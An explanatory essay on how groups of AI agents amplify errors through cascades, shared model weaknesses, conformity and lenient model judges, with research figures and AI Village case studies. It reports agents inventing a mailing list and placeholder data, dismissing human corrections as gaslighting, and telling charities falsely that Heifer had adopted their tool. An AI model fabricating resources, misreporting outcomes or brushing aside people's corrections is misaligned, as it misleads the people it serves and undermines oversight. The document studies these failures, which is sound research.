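# How groups of AI agents amplify their members' errors and biases

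## The claim that groups of AI agents amplify their members' faults

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An AI agent runs such a model in a software loop, in which the model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools (for example, by running code, searching the web or sending a message), observes the result, and plans again. A fixed script that calls a language model at set points is a workflow rather than an agent because it lacks this loop, although errors can spread through a workflow in much the same way. Words like "plan", "belief" and "bias" here describe patterns in a model's output and do not imply that the model has a mind.

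A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. An agent can do this by sending a message or by writing a file that another agent opens a week later. Ten copies of one agent count as ten agents because each has its own record of the task and acts on it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe four common arrangements of agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, guidance from Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations that control all their own agents. In the simplest, a single agent does the whole task. In another, an orchestrator splits the task among specialised agents and combines their results. These agents usually cannot see the whole task, so a bad split affects all of them. In a collaborative swarm, agents work on a shared problem without a leader and talk often with one another. A decentralised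 task force also has no leader, but each agent has its own ongoing job, such as stock, logistics or supplier relations, and communicates with the others only where their work connects.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the institute's August follow-up, drew on conversations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. It found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, except mainly in coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Elsewhere, agents could still interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

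### The claim of July 2025

The claim appears in the introduction to the 2025 guidance, in a passage on the amplification of existing risks. Reid and colleagues write that multi-agent systems "don't just accumulate single-agent risks; they transform them", and then name three transformations.

The cognitive limitations of single agents become cascading hallucinations. A hallucination is a fluent but unsupported statement, and it cascades when other agents use it as a premise for their own work. Communication errors become miscoordination across the whole system. In one example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout, even though neither agent has a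 false belief about its own field.

Finally, "individual biases become collective blind spots through reinforcement dynamics". A blind spot is a kind of error that an agent regularly makes without noticing. A collective blind spot is an error that the group as a whole fails to notice, even if one of its members sees it. Reinforcement dynamics are feedback in which one agent's adoption of a belief or behaviour makes others more likely to adopt it. The phrase does not refer to reinforcement learning, a method of training models.

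Reid and colleagues do not spell out the difference between accumulating a risk and transforming it, but a simple example shows it. Suppose five agents answer the same questions, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, at least one agent errs on 41 per cent of questions, so risk accumulates as agents are added. All five err together only once in 100,000 questions. If the agents instead have identical weaknesses and all fail on the same tenth of the questions, the average is still half an error per question, but every error is unanimous. This transforms the risk without increasing the number of errors, because disagreement among the agents can no longer warn anyone of a mistake.

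A group can also have a fault that its members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes how coordination can amplify individual biases, create a bias among agents that show none alone, or overturn one that they started with. Creating a bias is the clearest case of transformation, because the members have no biases to accumulate. Overturning a bias is also a transformation, and a welcome one. Reid and colleagues allow for such improvements. They write that interaction makes existing failures more or less likely, and they concede in a footnote that agents who vote or average their outputs can correct individual errors. "Transform" is therefore a weaker and more defensible word than "amplify", though their introduction treats the two as equivalent.

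The claim rests on a list of six failure modes, or specific ways a system can fail. The exposure ratings are based on judgement, not a count of incidents.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Arrangements with high exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's unexpected error passes to others, which build on it | All four |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread, omit or lose information as they exchange it | Orchestrator, swarm, task force |
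| Monoculture collapse | Agents that run on similar models fail on the same inputs | Orchestrator, swarm, task force |
| Conformity bias | Agents endorse one another's errors instead of checking them | Swarm, task force |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents act on wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do | Swarm, task force |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues its own target and the whole organisation does worse | Task force |

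### Three mechanisms in one sentence

The sentence about collective blind spots combines problems that the chapter on failure modes treats separately. The chapter links blind spots to monoculture, where the agents share a weakness before they communicate. It links reinforcement mainly to conformity, where agents pick up an error from one another. Transmission is an intermediate case, where an error passes along a chain of agents without their having to agree on it.

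In the simplest of these mechanisms, agents make the same error without communicating. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank's fraud detection system with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrase that the base model regularly misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This would happen even if the agents had no way to communicate. A monoculture here is a group whose agents share a base model, training data or prompts, and so tend to share errors. Using models from several companies only partly reduces the problem, since those models have similar designs and overlapping training data.

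In an error cascade, by contrast, one agent makes a mistake and the others act on it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and turns 10,500 units into 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at premium rates, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The figure stays at 105,000 while the money committed because of it grows, so their description of the error as growing at every step is not quite right.

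A measure of amplification therefore has to specify whether it tracks an error or the harm that results. An amplification factor divides the size of either one at the end of a process by its size at the start, so a factor above one means that it grew. Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked factual inconsistency claim by claim as text passed down chains of three agents. Their hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, a factor of 0.644. On balance the chains removed error, but factual consistency and quality fell slightly at each handoff. In the manufacturer's case, the factor would be one for the error itself and enormous for its cost.

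An agent that receives an error may amplify it, weaken it or correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these local responses and used them to predict how errors spread through the whole system, across three Qwen base models and six workflows. Their predictions reached a mean rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match in order), compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the local measurements. This is some evidence against a stronger claim by Reid and colleagues (2026), that failures cannot be broken down into the behavior of individual agents. The spread of errors seems to break down this way to a fair degree, provided the tester observes how each agent handles bad input as well as good.

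Reinforcement is different because each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the others to agree. Reid and colleagues give the example of a panel of agents at a consulting firm planning a product launch. One agent that strongly favours social media speaks early, the others go along with it, and trade shows and business partnerships drop out of the plan.

A second piece of arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each agent in a line has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error that reaches it. The error survives four handoffs 24 per cent of the time, and a long enough line is almost certain to stop it. Now let each agent see how many before it accepted the claim, and let every acceptance halve the next agent's chance of objecting: 30 per cent, then 15, then 7.5, and so on. The error survives four handoffs 53 per cent of the time, and even an endless line would leave it alive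 in about 51 per cent of cases. Extra agents are useful in the first line and nearly useless in the second. (The feedback is indifferent to truth, of course. If the early speakers happen to be right, it entrenches the right answer just as firmly.)

Experiments can distinguish these mechanisms. If agents make the same mistake when they cannot communicate, messages between them cannot be the cause. If a second agent makes a mistake only after receiving it from the first, the message transmitted it. If agents adopt a wrong answer more often after seeing four peers give it than after seeing one, the peers' agreement is part of the cause.

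### False consensus

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues restated the idea as "false consensus", in which several agents settle on the same wrong conclusion and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. They describe two ways it can arise.

The structural pathway is monoculture. A designer sets several agents to work on the same question, assuming that an answer many of them reach is more likely to be correct. This assumption fails when the agents share a base model, training history or prompt, because their errors then coincide. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that even separate models make similar errors. The dynamic pathway is conformity, an agent's shift towards what its peers say because they say it. Reid and colleagues trace conformity to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, which they attribute to training for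 agreeable conversation with users. In a group, this tendency leads agents to agree with each other. As evidence, they cite experiments in which agents give way to their peers.

The restatement improves on the 2025 version by reclassifying monoculture and conformity from failure modes to risk factors, which make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. A company can run fifty copies of one model for years without harm from their similarity, as long as nobody treats their agreement as evidence. The definition still has a small problem, because it requires the agents to both agree on the wrong conclusion and reinforce it, while the structural pathway requires no reinforcement.

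A remedy for one pathway may leave the other untouched. Blind voting, where agents answer before they see anyone else's answer, removes the pressure to conform, but it does nothing about a monoculture, because identical agents share the same weaknesses even when they answer separately. Reid and colleagues suggest using a mixture of models and prompts to address this. A language model that judges other agents' work will also approve their mistakes if it shares their weaknesses. Monoculture makes cascades worse too, because an agent with the sender's blind spots is less likely to catch the sender's error. The mechanisms are therefore likely to occur together in a working system, and it is not possible to tell from a bad outcome alone which of them was responsible.

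### Three baselines

A group that amplifies error must do worse than something, and the verdict can depend entirely on what that something is.

The most obvious baseline is a single agent working alone, which shows a buyer whether the group is worth having. A more demanding baseline is the same number of agents answering independently and then voting. Since these agents don't talk to each other, a difference between their results and the group's comes from the interaction. When each member knows only part of the information, the group should also be compared with a single agent that has everything the members know between them. Independent voters may all fail in this case because none of them knows enough, and only the fully informed agent shows whether the combined information was enough to reach the answer.

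Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a system with single agents, human teams, known best solutions and its own past performance. They discuss voting in a footnote but leave independent voters off this list, which is a serious gap.

Suppose eleven agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they all vote without contact, the majority is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If they instead speak in turn, with the first three giving their own opinions and the other eight adopting the majority view of those three, the group is wrong about 22 per cent of the time. That is better than the 30 per cent error rate of a single agent, but nearly three times the rate for independent voters. The final vote is also always at least ten to one, whether right or wrong, even though only three agents gave their own opinions.

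### What supports the claim

The substation, bank, manufacturer and consulting firm are invented examples. They illustrate what a failure would look like but can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. Reid and colleagues (2025) ran no experiments and took no measurements; they base their claim on argument and other people's research. They do explain how an organisation could take its own measurements. For the manufacturer, they propose planting the false figure of 105,000 in an isolated copy of the system and adding up what it costs in materials, overtime and transport.

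They also leave severity aside, arguing that the harm from a failure depends on where an organisation uses the system and how much risk it will accept. They consider only agents under one organisation's control, and focus more on unreliable models than on deceptive ones. These limits are sensible for a guide to risk analysis, but they mean that the sentence about collective blind spots is a hypothesis about mechanisms, and a list of possible failures cannot show whether groups more often magnify errors or remove them.

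There is some expert opinion on severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, in which anonymous participants see the panel's answers and reasons after each round and may revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the 24 kinds was multi-agent risks, defined broadly enough to include conflict and collusion between agents as well as cascading failures and a lack of shared information and trust.

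They were not among the panel's five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and false information. They were also not among the five that the experts still gave more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. But even with those precautions, the panel put all 24 risks above 5 per cent. These figures summarise the experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

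One anonymous panellist doubted that multi-agent risk should be listed separately, calling it "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". This was only one panellist's view, but it exposes a difficulty with the ranking. If a group of agents spreads a falsehood that one of them invented, the harm could count as a multi-agent failure or as false information, which the panel did place in its top five. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories overlap or interact, but that the survey had to label them separately. A risk that mainly makes other risks worse would score low in such a survey, even if it worsened many of them.

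## Models that make the same mistakes without talking

Asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer has a mathematical defence. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a jury is more reliable than its members. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

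P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters cast them. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if p is above one half, this probability rises as voters join and approaches certainty.

If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 5.8 per cent of questions. All five are right on 33 per cent of questions and all five are wrong on 0.03 per cent, so about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 is wrong.

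Keeping the agents apart is not enough to make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this inference "a tempting mistake". Voters who never influence one another still read the same evidence, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and these common causes push their votes in the same direction. Copies of a language model have far more in common than jurors do, including their training and often their prompt. (Agents that see one another's votes lose their independence in a second way, through conformity.)

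Suppose instead that the five agents share a weakness that makes them all fail on the same 10 per cent of questions, while their errors on the rest are independent. To stay at 80 per cent overall, each agent must be right on eight ninths of the remaining questions. The majority is wrong on about 1 per cent of those, so it is wrong on about 11 per cent of all questions.

| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 10% of questions |
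|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 5.8% | 11% |
| All five agree | 33% | 60% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 6 |
| The majority of a huge group is wrong | close to 0% | 10% |

Five agents are still better than one, but adding more agents can never bring the error rate below 10 per cent. Unanimity also becomes almost twice as common, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. An operator who watches only for disagreement would therefore think the second group is more reliable.

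The theorem does not apply to the shared 10 per cent, even if the two kinds of question are treated separately. The agents' errors are independent within each kind, but on the shared 10 per cent each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's competence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between independence and competence. The more common causes one holds fixed to make votes independent, the more likely it is that some of the resulting cases mislead everybody.

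### How often two models err alike

To measure how much language models' errors overlap, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

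The researchers took the leaderboard questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance.

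The 60 per cent figure has been cited more widely than the Hugging Face figure. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on monoculture, presents it as the result for the whole study, but it applies only to the 71 Helm models. Relative to chance, the overlap was greater on Hugging Face, where it was more than three times the random rate, compared with a little under twice on Helm.

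When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for other features. A shared architecture (the same underlying design) added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when company and architecture differed. On Helm, the regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on their errors about 13 points more often than an average pair, several times the effect of a shared company. Some agreement has no visible explanation. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

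The link between accuracy and shared mistakes may have a less worrying explanation. Good models may rarely choose absurd options, so their remaining errors fall on the one that is nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since every model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong for the same choice.

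In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They took the agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divided by the largest value that difference could have. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

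Shared errors matter even when models do not vote. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case some exclusion would be correct. But an applicant whom one firm's model underrates cannot count on another firm's model to rate them correctly.

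### Newer models

The most recent models in that study date from around the end of 2024. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. This corresponds to the shared 10 per cent in the worked example, and one of Chen's proofs uses the same two-part model of error. No vote among the 67 models, weighted or not, can be right on more than 94.8 per cent of these problems. The 5.2 per cent is a rough estimate, since 17 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

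Chen also shows that pairwise comparisons like those of Kim and colleagues cannot reveal this ceiling. Two groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and the same correlations between every pair, yet differ in how often all their members fail at once. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2 per cent of the mathematics problems, less than half the rate Chen observed.

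How often models appear to fail together also depends on the question format. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, with and without a list of possible answers. With the list, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without it, all the models failed on the same ten questions. A list lets some model guess correctly, which hides gaps that all of them share. It also supplies wrong answers that several models may choose. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often every model fails a question and exaggerate how often models give the same wrong answer.

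The overlap appears in several other fields:

- Law: fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote managed 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5.
- Forecasting: the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier work and not from the same questions.
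- Factual claims: *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT 5.4 on three datasets and found that on each of them the two agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts.

Estimation tasks show most clearly why adding agents helps less than expected. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated estimates from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the scatter. But most models' averages were off in the same direction. The correlation between models was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. If the 15 models had independent biases, averaging across them would shrink the bias by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. In three of four comparisons, the actual factor was 1.04 or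 less, almost no reduction. An audit found 5.5 per cent of the reference answers doubtful, but removing them barely changed the result.

Agreement among copies of one model can be misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from each model, which is like asking 50 copies separately. In one set of results on graduate-level science, at least 80 per cent of the answers matched on 77 per cent of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

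### Agents that act alike

Similar actions by agents can cause trouble even if none of the actions is a mistake in itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents had a way to communicate, so they could have divided up the work.

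The most wasteful case involved a job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each wrote a program that asked for a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Asking often is a sensible way for one agent to get a slot, but it fails when all the agents do it, so a test of a single agent would probably never have exposed the problem.

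Anthropic attributes this behaviour to "low variance", meaning that agents with the same model, software and context tend to do the same thing, even where people would make a wide range of choices. The company expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their histories will differ and they will presumably not all be Claude. It does not compare these agents with a group of people or mixed models on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the crowding comes from the shared model and how much from the situation. People also flood ticket sites, for example. As a remedy, Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a resource.

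### When one model checks another

Many organisations use one language model to judge another's work because human reviewers are slow and costly. Such a judge will approve errors that it shares and mark down correct answers to questions it would get wrong. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on scores by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

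Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Those models may also have been more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Stopping a model from judging itself therefore isn't enough to avoid this pattern. These are correlations, however, and nobody has yet made a judge less similar to a model, without changing the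 judge's abilities, to see whether its scores change.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what determines the size of the problem. Let two models check the same false claim separately, let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of accepting it, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

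The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared error. When two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims, 4 per cent would get past both if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 per cent get past both, so the second checker stops only about half of what the first one misses. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Improving both checkers so that each accepts only 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

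Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations. They tested 15 open models on five datasets of true and false claims, and took some verdicts from probes, which are simple classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Choosing a checker from another family did little to reduce joint acceptance because a checker that makes different mistakes may also make more of them.

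*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found even less benefit from switching model families. A judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The study tested six arrangements as replacements for the large Qwen judge. The one whose errors least resembled that judge's brought the largest gain, 10.0 points, while the one whose errors were most similar brought 3.0. The useful difference came from pairing a model that tended to avoid giving verdicts with one that gave them readily. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest choosing a checker by the errors it makes rather than by which company made it.

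Researchers can detect some of this shared error without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models accept both sentences, both are wrong about the false one. The method misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models that judge claims consistently are the most likely to fail in this way, so a good result on this test is weak evidence that they agree on the right answers.

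### How much independence a mixture buys

Reid and colleagues suggest mixing models to counter monoculture, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well that works. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the benefit as a number of independent votes. If k voters have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In the worked example with the shared weakness, the correlation is 0.44, so the five agents are worth 1.8 independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer to each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would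 be worth only 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of items. If the judges had been equally accurate individually but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. With independent errors, the expected rate would have been 0.02 per cent.

Using models from different companies did not help here. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each family was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People disagree on many of the items, so some of these errors are minority readings rather than mistakes. But on the items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the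 panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Four models from different developers each solved every problem alone. One of them, a Qwen model, produced twelve solutions to each problem, and the four models' most common answer determined which of these to accept. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method got 56.7 per cent right, compared with 36.7 per cent when the choice followed the majority of the Qwen model's own answers. No higher score was possible, because none of the twelve solutions was right on the remaining problems. Wrong answers to such problems can be almost any number, so different models' wrong answers usually differ, while their correct answers match.

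The advantage shrank where the models' errors could vary less. On graduate-level science questions it was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no vote can detect. This never happened on the competition problems, but it did on 3.0 per cent of the science questions and 14.3 per cent of the questions in a broad test with ten options each. Liu describes the rate as near zero for mathematics, though it was 4.0 per cent on a set of olympiad problems, higher than for science.

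Liu and Kohli use different baselines, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu compares a mixture of models with repeated answers from one model. Kohli compares a panel with its best member, which came within 0.2 points of the panel on one dataset and beat it on the others. The panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. Picking the best member requires questions with known answers, so an operator without them may reasonably prefer the panel's vote. An operator who has them should probably use them to find a good model before paying for a panel of nine.

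The other difficulty with mixing models is that two weaker ones can outvote a strong one, so mixing helps only if the extra models are good enough. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard test the majority vote scored 10 points lower on average than the group's best member. When the members were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

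Larger gains are possible in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of how far models can check one another's software, cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of agent-written code cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

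According to the same review, different developers' models overlap because companies train on much of the same public text and measure progress with the same tests. Some also build on a common base model or use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Goel and colleagues tentatively add that similarity rises more steeply with ability among models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture may not be enough to avoid this similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only a narrow range of diversity among models from 20 providers, which is partly why its diversity measure predicted correlated failure only modestly.

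Adding a different kind of check may therefore be more useful than adding another model. The Gradient Institute recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside model judges. A program that runs the code or redoes the arithmetic was not trained on the same text as the agents, so it is less likely to make their mistakes. The program can still be given the wrong instructions, and so can a panel of models of any size. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that such a panel judges software against a specification it did not write and cannot question. Even in a group that mixes different models, agents can still pass errors to one another in messages.

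## An invented contact list, and how errors pass between agents

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals for weeks at a time. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a memory file, and all four shared a group chat that the public could join.

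For their second goal, the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, a phone and then a mailing list of 93 people. It told another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to make a file and created an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. Anyone who saw that name could reasonably conclude that someone had exported 93 contacts and the file's contents had since gone missing.

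All four agents then tried to recover the contents. People in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed, but they kept searching for four days. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets. The agents eventually accepted that there was no list. Their event took place in a San Francisco park on 18 June, with 23 guests.

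### What kept the list alive

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, attributes the spread of the false belief to sycophantic agreement and says every agent lost more than eight hours to it. Trust in a peer explains why the other agents accepted the list at first. It does not fully explain why they kept believing in it after people contradicted it, because agents that tend to agree with whoever is talking should have agreed with the people too.

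The file probably made a difference here. It gave the other agents something concrete to point to, where before they had only o3's remark. Because the file was empty, it looked as if its contents had been lost and needed to be restored.

Memory also helped the agents' belief in the list persist. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that a Village agent stops after 40 actions and decides what to add to its memory file, which becomes part of its next prompt. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. These summaries tend to keep conclusions but omit the doubts and reasoning behind them. A note to recover the missing contacts, for example, would appear the next day as an established task. In a similar case, the agents wrongly thought they had lost some sign-ups, and one of the organisers told them that one agent had probably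 hallucinated the sign-ups, "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

The same process may have misled o3 itself. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated it as real, which the other agents did not do. Tekofsky guesses that the warning that the data was fake disappeared when o3 compressed its memory.

Accurate records can also support a false belief. Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which agents spent a day looking for a document that one or more of them had hallucinated, and then took people's corrections for gaslighting. The agents relied on their logs, which accurately recorded the search and a debate about the document's existence but were not evidence that it existed.

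However, information did not spread through the Village automatically. While the agents looked for the list, they ignored a good illustration for the story that Gemini 2.5 Pro had emailed to all of them, and used much cruder pictures instead. AI Digest does not know why the group kept pursuing a list that didn't exist but ignored an illustration that did.

Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment", meaning that it shows what can happen but not how often. It had only one copy of each model, with one history, so nobody can tell whether another copy of o3 would have invented the list or whether other agents would have believed it. Later models did better, and GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in this way by the end of 2025. By then, AI Digest had removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. In a few trials, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's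 goals was typically about as effective as the whole group.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

The number of contacts stayed at 93 throughout the search, so the error itself did not grow, although the effort wasted on it did. In a later case from the Village, the content of the error grew too.

In autumn 2025 the agents built a website that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits, and emailed charities to promote it. One charity, Heifer International, sent polite rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a reply meant the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus, which had understood its own rejection correctly, eventually described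 the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". By the end, according to Kozobarich, agents were telling charities that Heifer used it to check more than 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90 per cent.

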